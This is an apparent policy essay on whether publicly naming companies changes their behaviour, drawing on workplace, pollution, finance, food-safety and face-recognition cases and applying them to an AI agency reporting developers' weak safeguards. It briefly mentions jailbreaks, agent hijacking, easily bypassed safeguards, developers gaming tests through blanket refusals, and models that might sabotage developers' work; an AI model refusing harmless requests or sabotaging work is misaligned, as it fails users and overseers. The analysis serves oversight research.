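Workplace safety is a closer comparison, because the public learns about violations from the news. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about inspections that led to penalties above $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. It sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications but did not announce the cutoffs.

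A plant that OSHA fined $41,000 is probably much like one it fined $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to issue a press release about the first. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this difference to study what happened afterwards at nearby workplaces. If workplaces near plants fined just above the cutoff for press releases improved more than those near plants fined just below it, the publicity was probably the reason.

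After OSHA issued a press release naming a workplace, it found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within about five kilometres. By comparison, other research has found that a typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Injuries also fell after the press releases. Johnson's slides, *Regulation by Shaming* (2022), showed smaller improvements as far as 50 kilometres from the named plant.

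Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. An earlier draft, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017), gave a conservative figure of at least 40. The direction of the effect is more certain than the number of inspections needed to match it.

Workplaces improved more after publicity in areas with strong local newspapers, and did not improve where unions were weak. Johnson's explanation is that workers used the publicity to demand safer conditions, which is easier with a strong union. Business customers can also apply pressure. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Starbucks stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA issued a press release about the manufacturer.

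But managers who read about a neighbour's fine may also conclude that OSHA is likely to inspect them next. Fear of OSHA can't easily explain why the effect disappeared where unions were weak, since OSHA could fine those workplaces too. Still, OSHA could fine every workplace Johnson studied, whereas CAISI can't fine anyone, so its reports can change what companies do only through how readers react.

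AI researchers may have some of the leverage that unions gave workers in OSHA-regulated workplaces, because they are scarce and can easily find other jobs. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its employees objected. If a regulator found that a developer had ignored its own safety staff, the developer might worry more about the effect on recruitment than on sales.

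### Naming compared with fines

British Columbia named polluters and fined them during the same years, which allows a rough comparison of the two. From July 1990, its environment ministry published a twice-yearly list of operations that were violating their permits or otherwise worried officials. *Incentives for Pollution Control* (Foulon, Lanoie and Laplante, working paper 1999, journal article 2002) covers 15 pulp and paper mills from 1987 to 1996.

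When a mill appeared on the list for breaking its permit, it discharged about 1,100 kilograms a day less oxygen-depleting waste than its record would otherwise predict, a reduction equal to roughly 11% of the average mill's discharge. For suspended solids, the reduction was about 14%. Prosecutions had no measurable effect on either pollutant, and fines improved compliance for only one of them.

However, only 17 of the government's 126 prosecutions of these mills led to a fine, and the average fine was about C$34,000. Naming might do worse in comparison with large penalties imposed regularly.

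Stricter rules did more than either. In December 1990 the province tightened its pollution standards and raised the maximum fine from C$50,000 to C$3 million. Mills under the new rules discharged about 3,800 to 4,500 kilograms less oxygen-depleting waste a day, three to four times the reduction associated with appearing on the list. The difference was much smaller for suspended solids.

The list originally had a second part for operations "of concern", some of which were complying with their permits. The reasons for listing them were sometimes vague, and one entry referred to landfill waste attracting grizzly bears. Companies complained that regional offices applied the label inconsistently. Foulon and colleagues concluded that this second part seemed to have no effect on pollution, and the ministry dropped it in 1994. Officials who want a developer to change something should therefore probably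 specify the change.

A mill usually got onto the list after a bad few months and might have improved without being named. Foulon and colleagues partly addressed this by controlling for each mill's pollution in the previous year. But they studied only 15 mills, and 14 of them were listed at some point, which left only one never-listed mill for comparison.

### When the victims are not customers

The best evidence on what naming costs a company comes from British finance. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* began with 341 enforcement announcements made between 2001 and 2011. Armour, Mayer and Polo first removed those about individuals or unlisted companies. They then removed those where news had leaked, the compensation was unknown or other events could have moved the share price, which left 40 cases.

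For each company, they estimated how its shares normally moved with the market, using 260 days of earlier prices. The abnormal return on a given day is

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return),

where *α* and *β* describe the company's usual relationship to the market. They added up the abnormal returns for the day before the announcement, the day itself and the day after. They then subtracted the fine and any compensation, and treated the remaining loss as damage to the company's reputation.

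| Averages, as a share of the company's market value | Abnormal change in share price | Fine | Compensation | Change left after subtracting payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 cases | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | −1.41% |
| Customers or investors harmed (26 cases) | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | −2.31% |
| Third parties harmed (14 cases) | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0% | +0.43% |

The often-quoted ninefold ratio compares the 1.41% loss with fines alone. The loss was still about five times as large as fines and compensation combined.

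Part of the loss could have been profit the companies would no longer make from the banned activity. Armour, Mayer and Polo checked this by comparing cases where the misconduct had clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, with cases where it had not, such as poor protection of customers' data. The losses did not differ significantly, which suggests investors expected customers to trust the company less.

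Companies that had harmed third parties paid larger fines relative to their size, yet their share prices did not fall. Many of these companies had neglected checks against money laundering or failed to report transactions properly. Their own customers had lost nothing and had no reason to demand better terms.

The third-party result rests on only 14 cases, and a 95% interval runs from a fall of about 2.1% to a rise of about 2.6%, so a modest loss is still possible. The British results also may not apply everywhere. Share prices have moved much less when France's financial regulator announced sanctions, perhaps because French sanctions had a reputation for leniency.

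For AI, it matters whether a security flaw harms customers or third parties. CAISI's first DeepSeek report covered both agent hijacking and jailbreaks. A customer whose email-sorting agent is hijacked may lose passwords or money, whereas a customer who jailbreaks a model for help with a cyberattack benefits at somebody else's expense. Customers therefore have a strong reason to avoid models that are easy to hijack but only a weak reason to avoid models that are easy to jailbreak, even though jailbreaks could do far more damage.

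Like money laundering, the most serious AI risks mostly threaten people who are not the company's customers. A model that helped someone release a pathogen would harm millions of people who had never paid its developer. In a column about *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that regulatory penalties should be much greater when third parties are the victims, because the market adds no penalty of its own. Governments that rely on naming alone to address such risks would be using it where it is likely to have the least effect.

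Customers sometimes punish a company for harming strangers. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, BP's sales volumes and profit margins fell within weeks, according to research that Johnson cites. But a poor score on a jailbreak test is much easier to ignore than a disaster that killed 11 workers and was on television for months. Drivers could also easily buy petrol from another company.

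A business might also avoid a model that could harm third parties because it expects lawsuits, or because it thinks the government may force the developer to withdraw the model, as it forced Anthropic to do in June 2026. An agency could make its findings matter more to customers by explaining which rules or restrictions might follow from them.

### Improving the score instead

A company under pressure to improve its score will look for the cheapest way to do it, which may not be the way that most improves safety. Restaurant grading has shown how hard it can be to tell whether a better score means a safer product.

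Jin and Leslie's most influential finding was that grades reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by about 20%. They compared the change in Los Angeles with that in the rest of California, and used digestive illnesses unrelated to food as a second comparison. If food-related illness fell unusually fast in Los Angeles while other digestive illness did not, grades were the likely cause.

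Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2018), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected many more years of data and found another cause. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades began. Illness then fell sharply across Southern California in 1998, including in counties that had not changed their grading. The researchers applied the original method to those counties and found almost the same apparent effect.

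Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings that inspection scores rose and customers reacted, which may well be right. But without the finding that illness fell, it is much less clear that the higher scores made anyone healthier. Nearly thirty jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading between the original study and 2018. Officials and commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

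In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for bypass operations. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite compared elderly heart patients in those states with similar patients elsewhere. They found that surgeons shifted operations towards healthier patients, which improves a surgeon's score, and that sicker patients did worse. They concluded that the report cards had reduced overall welfare, at least in the short run.

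To see why surgeons might do this, suppose one has 80 patients with a 1% risk of dying and 20 with a 10% risk. On average, 2.8 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon turns away the 20 sickest, the death rate falls from 2.8% to 1%, even though the surgeon is no more skilful. The states adjusted their figures for patients' condition, but a surgeon can often see frailty that the records miss.

An AI developer can do something similar by training its model to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. Its score on harmful requests improves, but the model also refuses a nurse who asks about a lethal dose to avoid giving one. An agency can discourage this by publishing how often the model refuses harmless requests alongside its score on harmful ones. A developer can also train against the jailbreaks in a published test and leave the model open to slightly different ones.

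Secret test questions make that harder but do not guarantee a good measurement. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which companies competed on 13 benchmarks. Making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on ten of them but widened it on three. On a medical benchmark, for example, the private version happened to give more credit for general reasoning, which the simulated companies were already good at. Their scores rose, but their models were no more useful to people who needed medical knowledge.

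Scorecards based on companies' own documents are even easier to influence. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked 16 companies against 30 indicators drawn from their 2023 promises. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple scored 13% and the average was 53%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and they acknowledge that this lets companies control their own scores. A developer could gain points by describing security measures it already had. Another with excellent security might score zero because it kept its measures secret to avoid helping thieves. Pressure from such a scorecard would lead companies to publish more, which is useful if the problem is secrecy but not if it is weak security.

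Companies can also use a test as advertising. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate" across demographic groups when tested with a civil liberties group's method. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight* that this did not address the legal and ethical objections to how Clearview had obtained its photographs.

### Face-analysis companies after an audit

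The clearest early evidence that naming can change an AI product comes from academics rather than a government. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, audited software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. The audit used 1,270 pictures of politicians from three African and three European countries. The software was wrong about lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time and about darker-skinned women between 21% and 35% of the time.

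In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies that the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

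All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. These made far fewer errors and did better than Amazon's and Kairos's products. This fits the formula well, because the fault was embarrassing, easy to understand and fairly cheap to reduce with better training data, and customers had other suppliers.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is suggestive but not conclusive. The first audit did not include either company, so both might have been improving as quickly as the named companies from a worse start. The named companies also knew how the auditors had tested them, and Raji and Buolamwini used the same photographs again. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji and other researchers warned that companies might fix the task that an audit measures and neglect related ones. NIST's 2019 study still found large racial differences in many face recognition algorithms,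 although recognising a person is a different task from guessing their sex.

Amazon disputed the follow-up's methods. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, it suspended police use of its face recognition software. IBM withdrew from general-purpose face recognition that month, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a federal law governed it. The research, which had been public for more than a year by then, probably gave critics evidence, but the protests made many more people care.

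Raji and colleagues list voluntary moratoriums, lawsuits, congressional hearings and redesigned products among the effects of outside scrutiny of algorithms, but they also warn that companies can ignore an audit. They add that NIST failed for years to measure demographic differences in its regular face recognition tests and started only after *Gender Shades*. The audit may therefore have changed government testing as well as three companies' products.

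### Frontier developers after official criticism

DeepSeek's popularity after September 2025 is a poor measure of the effect of CAISI's report, because much else was affecting it. Australia and Taiwan had barred DeepSeek from government devices that February, so some of the most cautious users had stopped using it before CAISI published anything. CAISI also noted in its announcement that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

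DeepSeek lost ground to other open-weight models in 2025, according to usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Two DeepSeek models once handled more than half of OpenRouter's open-weight traffic, but by late 2025 no single model had more than about a quarter. However, this shift began in the middle of the year, before CAISI's report, and much of the traffic went to other Chinese models, such as Moonshot's and Alibaba's, which customers worried about Chinese AI would have been unlikely to choose.

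A better test would track American businesses' use of DeepSeek before and after 30 September and compare it with their use of Alibaba's Qwen models, which CAISI had not evaluated. If use of DeepSeek fell relative to Qwen, the report might be the reason. Download counts would not be enough, since a company can download a model once and then use it for millions of customers.

Customers could easily care more about price than about a warning. If UK AISI's hacking tests are a guide, a customer who switched from DeepSeek's V4 Pro to a comparable Anthropic model because of DeepSeek's poor safety record would pay about 45 times as much.

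It is also unclear whether DeepSeek strengthened its safeguards. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro focused on capability and cost, so it can't be compared with the 2025 jailbreak results.

Z.ai's record is a little more informative. About two months after CAISI reported weaknesses in GLM-5.2's safeguards, Anthropic's researchers found that simple techniques usually bypassed GLM-5.3's. The two teams used different tests, and Z.ai may have finished most of its work on GLM-5.3 before CAISI published. But this record shows no sign that criticism quickly led to robust safeguards.

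xAI responded much faster over Grok's sexualised images, announcing restrictions two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. The harm was visible, the victims were angry, and the fix was fairly simple. But Ofcom can impose large fines, the images were already a worldwide scandal, and other governments were threatening action. xAI might have acted at the same time if no regulator had mentioned it by name.

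DeepSeek and Z.ai faced criticism from an agency that could not punish them, whereas xAI faced criticism from several agencies that could. The cases are too different to compare properly, but they fit the evidence from British Columbia that naming is most useful alongside enforceable rules.

### A simulated regulator

Researchers can't observe what companies would have done in 2025 without CAISI's report, so simulation is an appealing alternative. Dave and colleagues built a simulation with six invented AI companies, a regulator, investors, a news outlet and 51 groups of customers. Each run covers 40 simulated months. In some runs, language models play the companies' strategy teams and the regulator's officials, while in others these roles follow fixed rules.

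The regulator can publish an advisory, but the simulation does not treat this as damage to one company's reputation. Customers judge a company by combining its benchmark scores with their own experience:

expected quality = *t* × score + (1 − *t*) × experience,

where *t* is how much they trust published scores. After an advisory, business customers and cautious individuals reduce *t* by 10%. For a cautious individual it falls from 0.50 to 0.45. An advisory therefore makes some customers rely less on everybody's scores, including those of companies that did nothing wrong.

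The companies' reactions are partly assumptions too. In the rule-based runs, a company the regulator has targeted moves two percentage points of its budget from research to safety for each recent intervention, up to a limit of six. Any increase in such a company's safety spending after the regulator acts therefore results from a rule the researchers wrote.

In one published simulation run, a critical incident reduced the market leader's share by 36 percentage points in a single month. The regulator did not order an audit of the company until five months later. The researchers also chose how strongly customers react to disasters, so the run is limited evidence that customers react to disasters rather than to officials.

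Dave and colleagues designed the simulation to study secret benchmarks. They offer it as a source of hypotheses and write that it "predicts no real market". A version in which an advisory lowered trust in the named company could still help identify which assumptions matter most, such as how easily customers can switch, but it could not supply the real values for those assumptions.

### Rivals, owners, governments and open weights

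The frontier AI market differs from restaurants and paper mills in ways that affect nearly every step by which naming could change a company's behavior. It has few developers, so an unhappy customer has few alternatives. All five models in UK AISI's anonymized 2024 tests had weak safeguards, so a customer who switched from one of their developers to another might have gained nothing.

On the other hand, when a named developer has few rivals, all of them will read about it. OSHA had to rely on local newspapers to reach other employers, but a CAISI report reaches every frontier developer within hours. Its effect on the companies it doesn't name could therefore be as important as its effect on the one it names.

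Ownership matters because a fall in the share price is one of the quickest ways for publicity to hurt a company's managers. DeepSeek had no publicly traded shares when CAISI first named it. A private company can still suffer if investors offer less money in its next funding round, but that may be months away, and outsiders will struggle to separate the effect of one report from other influences on the round. Z.ai has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, so researchers could apply Armour, Mayer and Polo's method to CAISI's reports on it, though with only two reports they would have to be very cautious about the results.

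Governments are an unusual audience because they can act on their own findings. If CAISI reported that a model was easy to hijack, federal agencies could stop buying it the same day, and contractors might follow. That would be a serious threat to an American developer with large government contracts, but a much smaller one to DeepSeek, which has little American government business to lose. CAISI has so far aimed its critical reports at the companies over which the US government has the least power as a customer.

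Open-weight models are the hardest case because the developer can't take back weights that people have downloaded, whereas it can replace a model on its own servers overnight. It can release a safer version, but someone who wants the old one for cyberattacks will keep it. Naming the developer can therefore improve only its future models, and may not do that if most users pay nothing and the developer has little revenue to lose.

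Many people, however, use open-weight models through cloud companies, which have their own customers and reputations. A cloud company can add filters, warn its users or stop offering a model, even if the developer ignores the criticism. When an open-weight model has weak safeguards, officials may achieve more by telling cloud companies which version is affected and which protections work than by trying to embarrass the developer.

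## When the agency is wrong

Publicity can harm an innocent company as much as a guilty one. Suppose an agency announces that a company's AI model writes working malware on request. The announcement could be wrong in four ways.

| Error | How it could happen here |
|---|---|
| The fact is false | The automated grader that scored the model's answers mistook broken code for working malware |
| The fact is true of somebody else | A hosting company had altered its copy of the model and removed the safeguards |
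| The fact is true, but the statement is too broad | Only one older version wrote malware, and the agency named the whole product line |
| The fact used to be true | The developer fixed the flaw between the test and the announcement |

Food and securities regulators have made all four mistakes.

### A false statement about DEBT Box

In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Digital Licensing, a Utah cryptocurrency company known as DEBT Box, of a fraud worth about $50 million. It asked a federal judge to freeze the company's assets without warning the company first. To show urgency, an SEC lawyer told the judge that the defendants had closed bank accounts in the previous 48 hours and were moving money overseas. The judge granted the freeze, and the SEC announced it in a press release.

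The defendants had closed no accounts in those 48 hours, and banks had closed many of the accounts earlier. When the company pointed out such errors, the SEC at first defended its claims. The judge lifted the freeze in October. In March 2024 he ruled that the SEC had acted in bad faith, and in May he dismissed the case and ordered the agency to pay about $1.8 million in costs. The dismissal left the SEC free to sue again, so it did not settle whether DEBT Box had defrauded anyone.

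DEBT Box got the asset freeze lifted within about three months because the SEC had gone to court, where a judge could check what its lawyers told him. The six Chinese companies that US agencies accused of distillation in 2026 had no such hearing.

AI testing has its own source of false facts, which is automated grading. Testers often use a second model to grade the first one's answers, because people can't read thousands of them. Suppose a model obeys 20 of 1,000 harmful requests and the grader is right 95% of the time. The grader will flag 19 of the 20 bad answers, but it will also flag 49 of the 980 refusals. The agency would then report a rate of 6.8% when the true rate is 2%. Reading the 68 flagged answers before publication would make the error obvious.

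### Tomatoes and cucumbers

In 2008 a strain of salmonella made more than 1,400 Americans ill. Early interviews showed that patients had eaten raw tomatoes unusually often, and on 7 June the FDA warned people nationwide to avoid several common types of tomato. It lifted the warning on 17 July and later that month found the strain on a pepper and in irrigation water at a Mexican farm. Investigators eventually mainly blamed jalapeño and serrano peppers, though they never entirely ruled out tomatoes. The tomato industry put its losses at more than $100 million. One South Carolina grower sued and lost, because US law shields most such decisions from claims for damages.

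The pattern in the interviews was real. People who eat fresh salsa eat tomatoes and peppers together but are more likely to remember the tomatoes.

Hamburg's health authority seemed to have better evidence in 2011, during a much deadlier outbreak of E. coli in Germany. On 26 May it announced that its laboratory had found dangerous E. coli on Spanish cucumbers. The bacteria were there, but five days later the laboratory finished identifying the strain and found that it was not the one making people ill. By then Spanish exporters were estimating their losses at €200 million a week, and the EU later paid growers in several countries more than €200 million. On 10 June the German authorities withdrew their warning about cucumbers and blamed sprouts from a German farm.

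An AI agency could easily repeat Hamburg's mistake. If testers find that an open-weight model misbehaves on a cloud service, the fault may be limited to that service's copy. The host may have compressed the weights, added its own hidden instructions or trained the model to refuse less. Comparing the digital fingerprint of the host's file with that of the developer's original is the equivalent of identifying the strain. If the host will not share the file, the testers can send the same requests to a copy downloaded from the developer.

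### Cranberries and soup

In 1959 the US government frightened people away from most of the cranberry crop with a warning that was true of only a few berries. Growers were allowed to use the weedkiller aminotriazole only after the harvest, and the FDA permitted no trace of it on the fruit. According to the New England Historical Society, the agency had seized three million pounds of contaminated Oregon cranberries in 1957 but did not test the 1958 crop because it thought growers would now follow the rules.

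On 9 November 1959, 17 days before Thanksgiving, Arthur Flemming, the secretary of health, education and welfare, announced that the FDA wanted a halt to sales of cranberries grown in Washington and Oregon in 1958 and 1959. Carl Anthony Online's *A Nation without Cranberry Sauce!* (2014) reproduces the wording, which names only those two states. But according to UF/IFAS (2024), the University of Florida's agricultural institute, officials also advised people not to eat cranberries if they didn't know where they came from. This advice cast suspicion on cranberries from other states too when shoppers couldn't tell their origin.

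The co-owner of a Massachusetts company recalled in an NPR interview that it lost orders for 40 trailer loads within an hour. By mid-November, sales of fresh cranberries were 63% lower than a year earlier and sales of canned ones 73% lower, according to Little on History.com. Laboratories later found traces of the weedkiller in only 1% or 2% of the fruit they inspected. Time's *Cranberries Redeemed* reported that 66% of the crop had gone unsold and that the government had promised growers $10 million for their uncontaminated stock. The government eventually paid about $8.5 million.

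The FDA had a better excuse for recalling all of Bon Vivant's soup in 1971, shortly before the company went bankrupt. Only five cans contained the botulism toxin, but the company's records were too poor to show which other cans were safe.

Most AI developers could tell an agency exactly which versions of a model share a flaw. But users may not know whether they are using one of those versions, because a chatbot does not always show which version is answering. Shoppers had a similar problem in the 1959 cranberry scare, when they could not tell which berries were contaminated. An agency that names a version should therefore also explain how users can check whether they are using it.

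### Japan's radish sprouts

A Japanese case is the best documented, because growers and the government litigated it for eight years. In July 1996 an outbreak of E. coli O157 in Sakai, near Osaka, infected more than 9,000 people, most of them schoolchildren, and killed three. An official timeline on WAM NET, a Japanese welfare website, records that within a week journalists had wrongly blamed conger eel sushi and then a cold noodle dish.

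The Osaka District Court's judgment (Courts of Japan, 2002) describes the health ministry's investigation in detail. Schools cooked their own lunches, but groups of districts shared menus. Every hospitalised child in the ministry's survey had been at school on 9 July in one group and on 8 July in another. Bread, milk and radish sprouts were the only uncooked ingredients that the lunches on those two days had in common. The bread and milk came from several suppliers whose delivery areas did not match the pattern of illness, but the sprouts all came from one farm. Residents of a nursing home that had served the same farm's sprouts also fell ill, and the DNA pattern of their bacteria matched the one found in Sakai.

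There was also a good deal of evidence against this explanation:

- Inspectors found no O157 in the farm's sprouts, seeds or wells, or in the lunches that schools had kept for testing.
- More than 95% of the farm's sprouts had gone to other buyers, with hardly any reports of illness.
- Two schools had shared a kitchen, yet 121 pupils fell ill at one and only two at the other.
- The survey missed 99 of the 497 hospitalised children, and officials counted blank answers as if the child had eaten the food.

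On 7 August the health minister, Naoto Kan, presented an interim report at a televised press conference. It concluded that radish sprouts could not be identified as the cause but could not be ruled out. Officials had finished writing the report before dawn that day. The agriculture ministry had already expressed concern about the effect on growers.

Kan didn't name the farm, but he revealed that it was in Osaka prefecture and was the only one that had supplied the schools. A crew from the public broadcaster NHK arrived there about ten minutes after the broadcast. Twelve of the farm's 25 customers cancelled their orders that day, and it shipped nothing, not even its other vegetables, until 2 September.

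Other growers suffered too. Imamura, Shimoda and Oda (2007) compared the ministry's wording with newspaper headlines and found that one national paper, the Sankei, had named radish sprouts as the source in its main headline and mentioned the doubt only in a smaller line underneath. Supermarkets all over Japan stopped selling sprouts from any farm. Two days after the press conference, the growers' association announced that 98% of shipments had been ruined.

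The ministry wrote to retailers to explain that it had meant only certain sprouts from one farm. On 15 August Kan ate raw sprouts in front of reporters.

The final report, on 26 September, concluded that sprouts shipped by the farm on 7, 8 and 9 July were the most likely cause. At the press conference, an epidemiologist sitting with Kan put the probability at about 95%, which was much stronger than the report's wording. The Yomiuri's headline that evening called the sprouts "95%" guilty.

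The interim announcement was too broad in its effect, since it cast suspicion on growers who had never sold anything to Sakai's schools. It was also out of date even if the ministry was right, because the sprouts it suspected had left the farm a month earlier and people had long since eaten them or thrown them away. The ministry had not checked whether the farm was still shipping sprouts. After sales collapsed, it announced that the farm's more recent sprouts were not a problem.

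An AI agency would make the same mistake if it publicised a flaw that the developer had already patched. It can avoid this by repeating the test on the day of publication. If the model is open-weight, the agency should still warn people who have the old version and tell them that a patched one exists.

### What the courts decided

The growers' association and 19 growers sued the government for 2.2 billion yen, The Japan Times reported. The Tokyo District Court rejected their claim in May 2001. The presiding judge thought the ministry needed to identify the most likely source to prevent similar outbreaks, according to the Associated Press' *Damages Suit by Kaiware Growers Against Government Rejected* (2001).

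The farmer, Hajimu Minamino, sued separately in Osaka for 52.5 million yen and won 6 million in March 2002. The Osaka District Court accepted that the ministry had a legitimate aim in informing a worried public. But the outbreak was fading by August, so the court saw no urgent need to publish before the investigation had finished or without letting Minamino reply. He could have pointed out that he disinfected his wells and that inspectors had found nothing wrong. The court also thought the 95% remark made a suspicion sound like an established fact. It awarded nothing for lost profits, because people were avoiding raw food anyway and even a careful announcement would have reduced Minamino's sales.

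In May 2003 the Tokyo High Court overturned the growers' defeat and awarded them 16.9 million yen, according to Kyodo's *High Court Orders Gov't to Redress Radish Sprout Growers* (2003). In its judgment, also published by the Courts of Japan, the court accepted that the ministry's conclusions were reasonable and that it had been right to publish something. But it faulted Kan for repeating the report's ambiguous wording without making clear which food people should avoid or what they should do, and for leaving journalists to work it out. The growers had suggested an announcement that limited the suspicion to sprouts one farm had shipped for school lunches on particular days. The judges thought this would have protected everybody else, and doubted that it would have hurt the farm any more than Kan's version did.

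The Osaka High Court upheld Minamino's award in February 2004, ruling that the studies were insufficient and that there had been no emergency, as The Japan Times' *Court upholds redress for farmer* (2004) reported. In December the Supreme Court rejected the government's appeal, and the state owed about 22.9 million yen in total (roughly $220,000 at the time), according to Japan Today's *Top Court Rejects State Appeal in 1996 Food Poisoning Case* (2004). The total was a small sum for the government and about 1% of what the growers alone had first demanded.

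Imamura and colleagues concluded from the outcome that ministries must allow for the way the press magnifies an announcement. They may be reading too much into the Supreme Court's refusal to hear an appeal. The two high courts had also criticized the announcement for different reasons, Tokyo because it was too vague and Osaka because it was too confident. An agency can satisfy both courts by stating exactly which product it suspects and how weak its evidence is.

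### Whether the sprouts were to blame

The courts found only that the ministry had not proved its case against the sprouts or had announced it badly. They did not rule out the sprouts as the cause, and the ministry's own yearbook of food poisoning, published in 1998, lists the cause as unknown. The sprout industry nevertheless regards the matter as settled, and Sproutnet's *Radish Sprouts Cleared of Outbreak* describes the outbreak as "falsely reported as sprout related".

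Watanabe, Ozasa and colleagues (1999), in *Factory outbreak of Escherichia coli O157:H7 infection in Japan*, investigated a smaller outbreak in Kyoto that began a few days after the one in Sakai. Of the sick workers who clearly remembered whether they had eaten the canteen's radish sprout salad, 59% had eaten it, compared with 39% of healthy workers. If the salad were harmless, a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The bacteria were indistinguishable from those in Sakai, and one of the canteen's four sprout growers was the farm that had supplied the Sakai schools.

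The Osaka District Court had considered the Kyoto outbreak but was not convinced. The distributor had mixed sprouts from several growers, so the canteen might have received none of Minamino's, and laboratories had found the same DNA pattern in many other places that summer. Later scientists have had fewer doubts. *Lessons Learned From Outbreaks of Shiga Toxin Producing Escherichia coli*, a review written after the German outbreak, treats Sakai as a sprout outbreak too.

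The ministry may therefore have been right about the sprouts. It had to pay because of how and when it spoke, so an agency that carelessly publicises a reasonable suspicion can lose in court even if nobody proves the suspicion false.

### How many alarms are false

Even a good test produces many false alarms when the fault it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose that 10 of 100 AI models are unsafe, and that a test gives the right answer 90% of the time for safe and unsafe models alike. It will flag 9 of the 10 unsafe models and 9 of the 90 safe ones. If the agency names the companies behind all 18, half of them will have done nothing wrong.

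A second test helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning that it does not tend to misjudge the same models as the first. Suppose the agency retests the 18 flagged models with another test that is also 90% accurate. On average, the second test will flag 8.1 of the 9 unsafe models but only 0.9 of the 9 safe ones, so nine out of ten models that fail both tests will be unsafe.

The same result follows from a rule about odds. Before any test, the odds that a model is unsafe are 1 to 9. An unsafe model is nine times as likely as a safe one to fail the test (90% against 10%), so each independent failure multiplies the odds by nine:

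1:9 → 1:1 → 9:1.

The improvement is much smaller if the tests share a weakness. Suppose half of the first test's false alarms come from a faulty grader that the second test also uses. Those 4.5 safe models will all fail again, along with 10% of the other 4.5.

| Models that fail | Unsafe | Safe | Share that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first test | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Both tests, if independent | 8.1 | 0.9 | 90% |
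| Both tests, if they share the faulty grader | 8.1 | 4.95 | 62% |

A second institute that uses the same requests and the same grader adds little to the first institute's findings. An independent check needs different requests and a different way of scoring the answers, and preferably different people.

Requiring two failures also means the agency misses more unsafe models. The first test misses one of the ten, and the second misses an average of 0.9 of the remaining nine, so the agency fails to name 19% of the unsafe models instead of 10%.

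The share of false alarms depends heavily on how common the fault is. If 50 of the 100 models were unsafe, one test would flag 45 unsafe models and only 5 safe ones. Vulnerability to jailbreaks may be at least that common, since all five unnamed models that UK AISI tested in 2024 had it. A second test matters more for rarer faults, such as a model's tendency to sabotage its developer's work.

In October 2001, a month after Japan found its first case of mad cow disease, officials learning to use a screening test got a positive result by chance. Laboratories set screening tests to catch as many infected animals as possible, and accept that many healthy ones will test positive too. Tokyo's government announced a suspected second case on 12 October, and a more accurate test cleared the animal the same day. Imamura and colleagues found that some newspapers confused "false positive" with "doubtful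 positive", two terms that sound identical in Japanese. Others criticised the health ministry for not announcing the screening result itself.

### The cost of keeping quiet

Kan had reason to worry about saying too little. In February 1996 he had apologised to haemophiliacs whom the health ministry had failed to protect from HIV in blood products. The Tokyo High Court recalled this scandal and several others, including thalidomide, in which victims accused the ministry of protecting a drug's manufacturer while knowing the drug was dangerous. The judges called the sprout announcement historic because the ministry had for the first time put consumers ahead of food producers before it knew the cause of an outbreak.

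Kan defended himself in 2004 by arguing that a government that had to be 100% certain could never warn anyone about mad cow disease or bird flu. He was right, but neither high court had required certainty. How sure an agency needs to be depends on how much harm its silence would cause.

Let *p* be the chance that the company's product is dangerous, *H* the harm that a warning would prevent if it is, and *L* the company's loss if it is not. A warning does more good than harm, on average, when

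*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*).

Suppose a false alarm would cost a developer $30 million. If a warning could prevent $270 million of harm, the agency should issue it once it is more than 10% sure, so a single failed test would be enough in the earlier example. If the warning could prevent only $3 million of harm, the agency should wait until it is 91% sure, and even two independent failures would not quite be enough. The formula gives equal weight to a dollar lost by a company and a dollar of public harm, but many people would give more weight to deaths.

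*H* includes only harm that the warning can still prevent. By the time Kan spoke, the suspect sprouts were gone and new infections were dwindling, so a warning could prevent very little. The same evidence might have justified a warning in mid-July, when children were still falling ill.

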